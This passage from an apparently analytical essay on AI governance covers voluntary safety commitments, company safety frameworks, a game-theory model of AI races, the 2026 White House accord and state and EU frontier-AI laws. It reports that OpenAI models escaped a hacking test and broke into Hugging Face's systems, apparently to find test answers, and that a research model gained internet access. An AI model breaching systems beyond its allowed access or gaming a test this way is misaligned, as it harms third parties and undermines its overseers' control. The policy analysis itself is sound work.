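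The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could in principle give developers' voluntary promises some force. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a public promise that a company never meant to keep may count as deception. But a court would have to decide what the company had promised, which is hard when the promise is to "empower" a team or "advance" privacy.

### What the companies could show

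In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the wording of the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no tests. They applied the tests to all 16 companies, which gave 480 scores. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76 per cent, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. A company passed a test only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

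| Company | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon | 67% |
| Meta | 67% |
| Nine others, including IBM and Nvidia | 37% to 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53 per cent. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies that signed first were already doing more of what the promises required, although the result could also mean that membership helps. The scores do not measure how much any company changed because it had signed. For instance, every company passed the test of reporting its models' capabilities, but companies also report capabilities to advertise their models.

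The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On average they passed 17 per cent of the tests in this area, and eleven of the 16 passed none. This gap is especially serious because anyone who steals the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can get the copies back.

Some of that gap is probably an artefact, because companies have good reason not to tell thieves how they guard their models, and several of the eleven develop few models of their own. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each passed two of the three tests without publishing anything that would obviously help a thief, so others could have disclosed more.

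The overall scores also count every test equally. A company that kept every promise except those on securing model weights would score 27 out of 30, or 90 per cent, and look like the safest company in the table. An average is a fair summary of ordinary corporate conduct, but it can mislead about catastrophic risk, where one missing safeguard can matter more than the 27 tests the company passed.

Some results bear more directly on the most serious risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented testing for all the risks the White House had listed, and only those two had agreements to share non-public information with the government. Although OpenAI scored highest overall, only Google and Inflection could show that their trust and safety teams had real authority.

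Wang and colleagues thought the 2023 commitments had a key design flaw because nobody had set up a way to monitor them or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out. They wanted future commitments to be more specific, to fit each company's business, and to require a public report, perhaps six months later, on what each company had done.

### Seoul and the safety frameworks

The next set of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from countries including China, South Korea and the United States made commitments on managing AI risks, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The number later rose to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, setting out which capabilities it considered dangerous and what it would do when a model reached them. The companies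 also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first framework that ties a model's safeguards to its capabilities. The company names a capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the framework requires the company to add specified safeguards before releasing it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, though no law required them, because its tests could no longer rule out that the model could give such help.

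METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in March 2025. That is a reasonable result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it, though eight more companies should have published one under the Seoul commitments.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) also lets companies revise their frameworks as the science develops if they publicly explain their reasons. A company can therefore weaken its framework considerably without breaking its commitments.

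OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all revised their voluntary safety frameworks, though not always in the same direction. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training of a more dangerous model until safeguards were ready, arguing that pausing alone would achieve little while its rivals continued. In place of that promise, it added regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Outsiders now learn more about the risks from Anthropic's models, but the company has fewer obligations to act on them.

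### If a rival does not match

Anthropic's reason for the change had already appeared in the frameworks. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall danger. A footnote in Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed a similar exception but committed the company to press the US government for regulation if it used the exception. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted them.

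Whether such a clause is reasonable depends on the danger. A criminal who wants help with a weapon needs only one model. If a rival's model already gives that help to anyone who asks, a second model that does the same adds little danger, just as a second careless DNA supplier adds little once a buyer has found the first.

Accidents are different, because each model can fail in its own way. If one company's model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's has the same chance independently, the combined chance is 9.75 per cent. The second company has almost doubled the risk, and the first company's conduct does not excuse that. The frameworks leave the company to decide which kind of danger it faces while it is losing customers to a less careful rival.

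### A model of the race

A better argument for these clauses comes from game theory. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams racing for a large prize. A careful team spends resources on safety precautions and moves at speed 1. A careless team skips them and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but if it wins or draws, there is a probability *p* that a disaster makes it lose everything.

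The table uses *s* = 1.5 and *p* = 50 per cent and ignores small costs. Two careful teams share a prize of 100. A careless team that wins alone takes two-thirds of the time, so the prize is worth 150 to it for the same amount of work. Allowing for the risk of disaster reduces this to 75.

| Average reward to a team that is | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | About 0 |
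| Careless | 75 | 37.5 |

Each team does better by being careless, whatever the other does, yet both would get 50 instead of 37.5 if both were careful. Han and colleagues model teams that copy whichever approach has been more successful. When the chance of disaster is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 33 and 78 per cent at this speed, the teams become careless even though they would be better off careful. Above that range, they learn to be careful without help. Below it, both gain from taking the risk, so a regulator that punishes all risk-taking makes them worse off. Because a regulator often cannot tell how dangerous a new technology is, Han and colleagues looked for a rule that would work without that knowledge.

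Their answer is a pledge that each team can make before the race, to be careful if the other does the same. A team that refuses may take risks without punishment, but its rival will then be careless too, so the refusing team gets 37.5 instead of the 75 it would get against a careful rival. Two teams that pledge and keep their word get 50 each.

A team that pledges and then cheats still gets 75, so only an expected penalty worth more than 25 would deter it. In the model, the penalty slows the cheat down. With one of the settings Han and colleagues tried, the cheat slows from 1.5 to 0.5, while the honest team slows from 1 to 0.7 because it spends some effort on punishing the cheat, so the honest team wins. An outside institution can impose the penalty instead. Han and colleagues found that pledges backed by either kind of penalty led to good outcomes in every kind of short race they considered.

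The clause about rivals resembles the conditional pledge. A company that will be careful only if its rivals are gives them a reason to be careful too, because they could easily gain an advantage over a company that was careful regardless.

In the model, a disaster harms only the team that caused it. Once an accident can harm the public, a team that responds to a rival's carelessness with its own punishes bystanders as well as the rival, and the "low-risk" zone where both teams gain by taking chances may include risks that nobody else would accept. To work, a pledge against a catastrophe needs a penalty that hurts whoever breaks it without making the world more dangerous, such as a large fine or an order to stop. The 2023 and Seoul promises had no such penalty.

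### Hugging Face

In 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of two of its models, one of them unreleased, after reducing their tendency to refuse such work. The models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently because they had inferred that the test answers might be there. OpenAI said the models were extremely focused on finding a solution, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

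The 2023 commitments were about making products safe before public release. This harm happened inside the company during a safety test, with a model that no customer had seen. A commitment about release does little to contain a system that can cause damage before then.

The New York Times later reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months earlier. According to company emails, executives had asked for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises that report and a class action over the break-in. The suit accuses OpenAI of violating California's law against computer fraud.

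The engineers who reported the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom could turn to an agency with the power to shut the plant, but OpenAI's staff had no equivalent because no regulator licensed the company's tests. The lawsuit may bring compensation, and the threat of others may make developers more careful. Anthropic warned investors in its share offering prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of uncertainty about which laws applied. But a lawsuit works only after somebody has been harmed, and only if the company can pay.

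Nobody has reported a catastrophe from the break-in, so correction after the fact was still possible. OpenAI did correct some things.

### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, according to Axios. From 20 September to 1 October the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described that pause in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company has also begun to require written safety cases, which set out the evidence that a model is safe enough, and to require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and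 then to release.

During the second pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

One of the leading developers stopped twice in six weeks without a regulator ordering it to, and the changes that followed came faster than any statute could have. This is evidence for soft law and against sceptics, who often assume that no company in a race will stop voluntarily.

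The pauses are weaker evidence about how long restraint can last. The first lasted about two weeks and the second eleven days. OpenAI chose when they began and ended, as the flu researchers had in 2012, and the second pause followed a containment failure. If the fix had taken a year, rivals would have pulled ahead, and OpenAI's framework allowed it to reconsider its safeguards if they did. The pauses are also little evidence of how a developer that cares less about its reputation for safety would act.

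### Asking to be held back together

Many employees of frontier AI developers say their companies cannot slow down alone. More than 1,200 signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They believe their companies are close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

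The signatories asked for a workable way to slow AI development, because every company and country is under pressure not to be the first to slow down. They did not call for a pause. The signatories, who are themselves part of this competition, were describing the problem shown in the table above.

They agree on little beyond that, as The Decoder found in comments some of them published. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

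A freeze on capabilities would protect whichever companies were ahead when it began, much as a screening law benefits large DNA suppliers. It is hard to see all of the signatories as protecting a position, though, because they include people from Meta and Thinking Machines as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the lead can change quickly. The request commits nobody to anything yet, and agreeing that there should be a way to slow or stop development is much easier than agreeing when to use it.

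### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, during OpenAI's second pause, President Trump met AI executives at the White House and signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with six of them: Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg had reportedly proposed the accord at a state dinner and then drafted it, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

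Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes what does not.
3. An independent external auditor that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

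This improves on the 2023 promises in one respect, because it covers training as well as release. Under the first layer, companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This wording appears to be a response to the Hugging Face incident.

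CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Duball reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misused AI, but he did not name the FTC, the agency best placed to act when a company breaks its promise. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

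The accord does not address the pace of AI development. The developers had asked for help with this, which no company could manage alone, but the White House gave them a list of steps that each could take independently. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. On the same day, Trump said that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails".

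The accord also had no dates at first. These were added on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
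| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Aim for independent board members to meet and check its compliance |

These deadlines make the accord more precise, as Wang and colleagues had recommended. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has hired an auditor, but judging the auditor's quality is harder. The accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits, and it commits companies only to "aim" for the board meeting.

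The external audit is the accord's most promising layer, but also the one where its weakness is clearest. The auditor judges whether a company's controls work as the company intended. If a developer decides to check one conversation in a thousand for advice on biological weapons, an auditor can confirm that it does, but would need a standard to judge whether it should check all of them. The companies have until the end of January to write their own standards.

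Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article about a "giant loophole" in the accord, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells this kind of audit and would benefit from stricter accreditation, but the question is fair. An auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client chooses it, pays it and can replace it. INPO applied the same standards at every plant, and the utilities could not choose a more lenient inspector.

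People have disagreed about mandatory audits since before these commitments were made. IAPP's *Spilling the tea on AI accountability*, an analysis of comments sent to a federal agency, found broad support for audits but disagreement over whether the law should require them and whether outsiders should carry them out. The Joint Commitment specifies outside auditors but leaves open whether the law should require audits.

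### A first step, or a substitute

In October 2026, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, criticised the accord in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* for leaving companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026). The same month, Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, called it "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. He saw the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but accepted that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londoño, 2026).

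Londoño and Wheeler agree more than those titles suggest. Londoño does not support every voluntary scheme. An earlier article, the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño*, criticised a White House framework for testing AI because it was both voluntary and unpublished, and argued that it would not reassure anyone. Wheeler does not object to companies writing the first draft of standards. When AI executives proposed common standards to G7 leaders in the summer of 2026, his Brookings article *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society took part and somebody could enforce the resulting standards.

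Events since September partly support each of them. In Londoño's favour, a vague text acquired dates in about nine weeks, while Congress remained deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that technology had already made the House's earlier report on AI obsolete. The federal government may be able to produce only a voluntary standard for now, although some states have begun to require safety frameworks by law.

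Wheeler's objection still applies to the new deadlines, because they specify when companies should have standards but not what those standards must achieve. A company could meet every deadline and still be as unprepared as OpenAI was before its models broke into Hugging Face. If a company missed them all, the White House could do nothing under the accord except complain. Trump has suggested that about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise", but watching was not enough at Peach Bottom, a plant INPO had been watching for years.

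## The first binding laws for frontier AI

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, lets the state take a company to court for breaking its own safety framework, which the White House cannot do under the Joint Commitment. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act, a much broader law, also places duties on the developers of the most capable models.

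### Promises as a stopgap

Researchers were arguing for binding laws on frontier AI before any existed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to control. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, even after release. Developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model already in use. And a model can spread quickly, since anyone who downloads or steals it can copy it. The paper called self-regulation an important first step but said that governments would have to help set standards and make companies comply.

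*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called on AI companies to make "if-then" commitments, like those in the published safety frameworks, but only "to bridge the time until regulations are complete". Regulators would then draw on the best of these commitments to write standards for every developer.

Under the regulation Bengio and colleagues propose, a developer would have to show, in a written safety case, that its plans keep risk within limits set by the government. They place the burden of proof on the developer because current tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. For exceptionally capable models, they argue that governments should be ready to license development and to halt it.

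Requirements would also tighten automatically when models reached certain milestones, and relax if progress slowed. This could make agreement easier, because a legislator who doubts that AI will ever help a novice build a weapon can still support a rule that applies only if it does. But somebody would have to use the same imperfect tests to decide when a model has reached a milestone.

### General principles before detailed rules

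Legislators who want binding rules still have to decide how specific to make them. A food safety law could tell restaurants to keep food safe, or to store chicken below five degrees. An inspector with a thermometer can quickly enforce the temperature limit, but it doesn't cover hazards its drafters overlooked. The general duty covers those hazards, though the restaurant and the inspector may disagree about what it requires.

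*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to frontier AI. A principle might require models to be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test them with a particular protocol. Rules are easier and less expensive to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know which conduct would best serve its aim.

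Schuett and colleagues recommend making this choice separately for each requirement, by asking how detailed it should be at most and who should write the details. They work through nine safety practices, including tests for dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and the reporting of vulnerabilities. The answers can differ within a single law. A rule that only named employees may copy a model's weights would probably still make sense in five years, and an inspector could check compliance. A fixed list of questions to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons might be obsolete within months, and a developer could train its model to pass the test.

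Overall, they recommend that governments begin by making broad principles binding, with a few specific rules where practice is already settled. They also recommend that regulators and independent third parties closely supervise how developers apply the principles, and that governments urgently build up their regulators' expertise so that the law can become more specific as safety practices mature.

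Schuett and colleagues base this plan on seven assumptions. The risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and many safety practices are still new. Developers are best placed to improve those practices, but their incentives differ from the public interest. Regulators lack expertise and information, but they can judge a company's methods better than they can write detailed rules. Finally, developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires. Anyone who rejects these assumptions may reasonably prefer more rules from the start.

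The plan's main difficulty is that it needs close supervision from regulators but assumes they know too little. As the Convention on Nuclear Safety showed, a broad duty has little effect unless someone competent can judge whether a company has met it. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, less than four months before the state's law was to take effect (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

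### Four laws

The three American laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the model for the other two, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
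|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same | Generally over 10²⁵, plus any the Commission designates |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same | No fixed figure |
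| Before or at release | Publish a report on the model and its risks | Same | Same | Test the model, and assess and reduce its risks |
| After an incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher |

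Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that Illinois copied New York's scale of fines. In all three states, the heaviest duties, including having a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers mainly have to publish basic information about each model and report incidents. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues note in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that in the EU, developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

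Moving to another state would do little to help a developer avoid these laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that each state's law applies to any developer whose models people in the state can use, which in effect covers every major developer in the world.

The threshold for training operations is a weaker part of the design. According to Crowell & Moring, only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, though analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of operations is also an unreliable guide to ability, because training methods improve. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a year after a model is trained with 10²⁶ operations, a developer could match it with 4 × 10²⁵. A model below the threshold is not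 a "frontier model" under the state laws, however capable it is. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the European Commission can designate a model below it.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one of three ways, to a single incident that causes harm on the scale shown in the table. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Without meaningful human supervision, it might carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. The laws exclude risks from information that anyone could easily find elsewhere, and they do not count a fall in a company's share price as harm.

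The threshold is low compared with the dangers that prompted these laws. The crash of one full airliner would kill enough people to exceed it, and a large developer could pay for $1 billion of damage. A low threshold makes sense for a law that mostly requires companies to report information, since officials want to hear about dangers well before they threaten millions of people. But the maximum fines for mismanaging a risk to 60 million people are the same as for a risk to 60.

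The words "single incident" also exclude harm that accumulates over many incidents. If a model working unsupervised stole $1 million from each of 2,000 companies in unrelated attacks, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. The EU avoids this problem by defining systemic risk without figures, as a danger that can spread at scale and that threatens, for example, public health, safety or society as a whole. This definition gives the Commission more discretion and developers less certainty, the trade-off that Schuett and colleagues describe.

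### Companies write their own rules

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including how it decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects model weights, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The statute sets no minimum standard of safety for models. Nothing in it would clearly forbid a framework that lets the company release a model able to help make nerve gas if its chief executive judges that the benefits justify it.

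California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A California Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch". New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version that December after pressure from the technology industry, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Both states dropped the general safety standard but kept the duty to publish.

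The laws still improve on a voluntary promise. Breaking a framework is now unlawful in itself, so a court no longer has to decide whether the breach deceives consumers. Misleading statements about catastrophic risk are also unlawful, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to let them raise concerns anonymously within the company. OpenAI's worried staff could have used these channels in 2026. But SB 53 doesn't let the attorney general stop a dangerous test the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

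Making a promise enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer pledges to stop training if a model becomes able to copy itself to other computers, while a second pledges only to "consider appropriate measures". If both keep training such a model, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not. A company can also revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the law did not require the company to keep that pledge.

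A rule meant to prevent irreversible harm has to work the first time. The state laws require a developer to publish its report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" release, but no one has to approve the report, and officials may first read about the risks on the day customers start using the model. The laws make it more likely that somebody will learn of a danger early, but they don't let officials hold back a model while investigating.

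Illinois goes somewhat further. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor each year and publish its report, with sensitive details removed. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on its findings. These conditions are stricter than anything in the Joint Commitment. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and the audit covers whether the developer has met its legal duties, not whether its framework would prevent a catastrophe.

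From January 2027, Illinois will also forbid large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file an annual disclosure and pay a fee. This requirement resembles a licence without a safety test. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

### The European exception

The EU AI Act comes closest to the plan that Schuett and colleagues recommend. It sets a binding principle that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, and leaves most of the detail to a code of practice published in July 2025. Developers can decline to sign the code, as Meta did when it came out, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

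Under the code's safety chapter, developers are to examine at least four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer must decide what level of risk it would accept and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. As in California, much of the content comes from the company, but the AI Office can examine the company's documents, test the model and object that the safeguards are inadequate. The Commission can then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for refusing.

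This is soft law with a backstop, much like the American nuclear system. But a developer can release a model in Europe without waiting for approval, while a reactor needs a licence before it starts. A recall would work for a model that runs on its developer's own computers, but it could not retrieve weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

### Near misses

Developers have to report only fairly serious incidents to the American states. They must report the theft of a model's weights as such only if it leads to death or injury, and the same applies to loss of control over a model. The main exception to this requirement of harm is when a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

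OpenAI's lawyers could plausibly have argued that the law did not require the company to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody has reported any injuries, and the models were taking a hacking test at the time, though the test was not designed to make them escape.

When a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse before the Three Mile Island accident, nobody was hurt, so a rule like California's would probably not have required a report, even though other operators needed the warning. The European code is better on this point because it calls for developers to report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

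Outsiders will learn little from the American reports, because all three states exempt them from public records laws. California and Illinois will publish anonymised summaries, but these may be too vague for one developer to learn from another's mistake. Secrecy has a purpose, since a detailed account of a security failure could help the next attacker. INPO also keeps its findings private, but it passes the technical lessons on to every plant.

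### A fine of one million dollars

The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about every ten and a half minutes. For a company that barely qualifies as large under the law, the maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The smallest property loss defined as catastrophic is $1 billion, a thousand times the fine.

A better comparison is between the fine and what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose its framework requires another month of safety work, and the delay would cost $100 million in lost sales. A $1 million fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to pay. Under the European maximum, the company could owe $1.5 billion, so the expected fine would exceed the gain if the chance of paying in full were above about 7 per cent.

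A state could allege several violations, but it would need to prove a hundred first violations, each fined at the maximum rate, to match that gain. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might also drive away customers and staff, and would help anyone who later sued. These effects would probably deter a company with a reputation to protect more than the fine would, but they would do less to restrain a company that customers choose mainly for its price.

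### Suing after a catastrophe

Some people prefer to rely on lawsuits, which do not require officials to predict what will go wrong. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force through negligence law, because American courts ask what a reasonable company would have done. In 1932 a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none either, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. An AI company therefore could not excuse poor safety simply by showing that its rivals were no safer.

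Kierans and colleagues apply this reasoning to a guideline from NIST, the American standards agency, which suggests having a plan to halt an AI system that poses unacceptable risks. They conclude that the many developers without such a plan are apparently already failing in their duty of care. This goes rather too far, because NIST tells companies to use its voluntary framework as suits their needs, and a court could treat the guideline as evidence of good practice without being bound by it. Also, in an ordinary negligence case, nobody can sue over a missing plan until its absence has caused harm.

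Liability could work fairly well at the lower end of what the states call catastrophic. A company worth $200 billion can pay for $2 billion of damage, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to be careful. If the damage were $10 trillion, the same company could pay at most 2 per cent of it. Shavell described this problem of companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause, and larger fines would not solve it either.

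Victims would also have to prove what caused the harm. Kierans and colleagues cite medicine, where patients struggle to show whether a doctor or an AI system made the mistake, even though the doctor was supervising the system. Tracing a pandemic to advice from a particular model would be much harder. The EU planned a directive that would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems, but abandoned it in 2025.

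Kierans and colleagues suggest getting companies to document their safety work by following the model of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of American nuclear operators and ensures that victims receive some compensation quickly. A federal body would certify companies that met high standards and reward them with a cap on liability. As Kierans and colleagues acknowledge, a cap does not reduce the harm itself. It also weakens the incentive to take care, so certification would have to be strict enough to make up for that. Strict certification would require a capable regulator, and much of the point of relying on lawsuits was to avoid needing one.

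The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, offered a worse bargain. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. A merely negligent developer could have avoided paying damages by publishing documents it wrote itself.

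### The case against early rules

Opponents of binding rules can argue that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations will quickly become outdated. Legislators chose a number that was easy to measure, but as training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models could fall below it. California's technology department must review the definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. A detailed safety standard might age just as badly, and companies would have to keep spending money and staff time on meeting it instead of on more useful precautions.

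Opponents also fear that licensing would leave regulators with less evidence for writing standards. Bengio and colleagues themselves observe that developers often discover a model's capabilities only after release, so a licensing system that kept models from the public would delay some of those discoveries. This is a serious objection to licensing, though a developer could learn a good deal by first giving access to a small group. It hardly applies to the American state laws, which do not delay releases and were designed to produce information.

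The deeper objection is that rules for a few developers target the wrong place. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. They argue that drastic measures to contain a superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a more ordinary technology.

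Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop the alternative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, for instance, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them. They argue that the AI industry and some of its fiercest opponents both wrongly assume that a sufficiently capable model would quickly overcome such obstacles. This assumption makes slowing the technology look to those opponents like the main way to stay safe.

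Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a strict rule for five companies gives limited protection, because a criminal can use a model from a sixth. They therefore favour a broad range of defences centred on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. These could include fixing flaws in hospital software before attackers find them, keeping paper backups, screening DNA orders, and preparing to make vaccines quickly.

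Resilience directly answers the argument from catastrophe by making the possible loss smaller. In the earlier example, launching a technology with a possible loss of 400 was worth −22, against 9 for waiting. If better defences reduced the loss to 80, launching would be worth 10, more than waiting. Society could then let the technology go ahead and correct mistakes afterwards, as the defenders of soft law recommend.

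But the defences have to be ready before the danger arrives. If organisations change slowly while AI improves quickly, as Kapoor and colleagues believe, hospitals and water companies may still be replacing old software when a model able to attack it becomes available. A single attacker could use that model without having to reorganise anything. Some harms may also leave little to recover. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria, for example, doubt that any defence could protect whole ecosystems.

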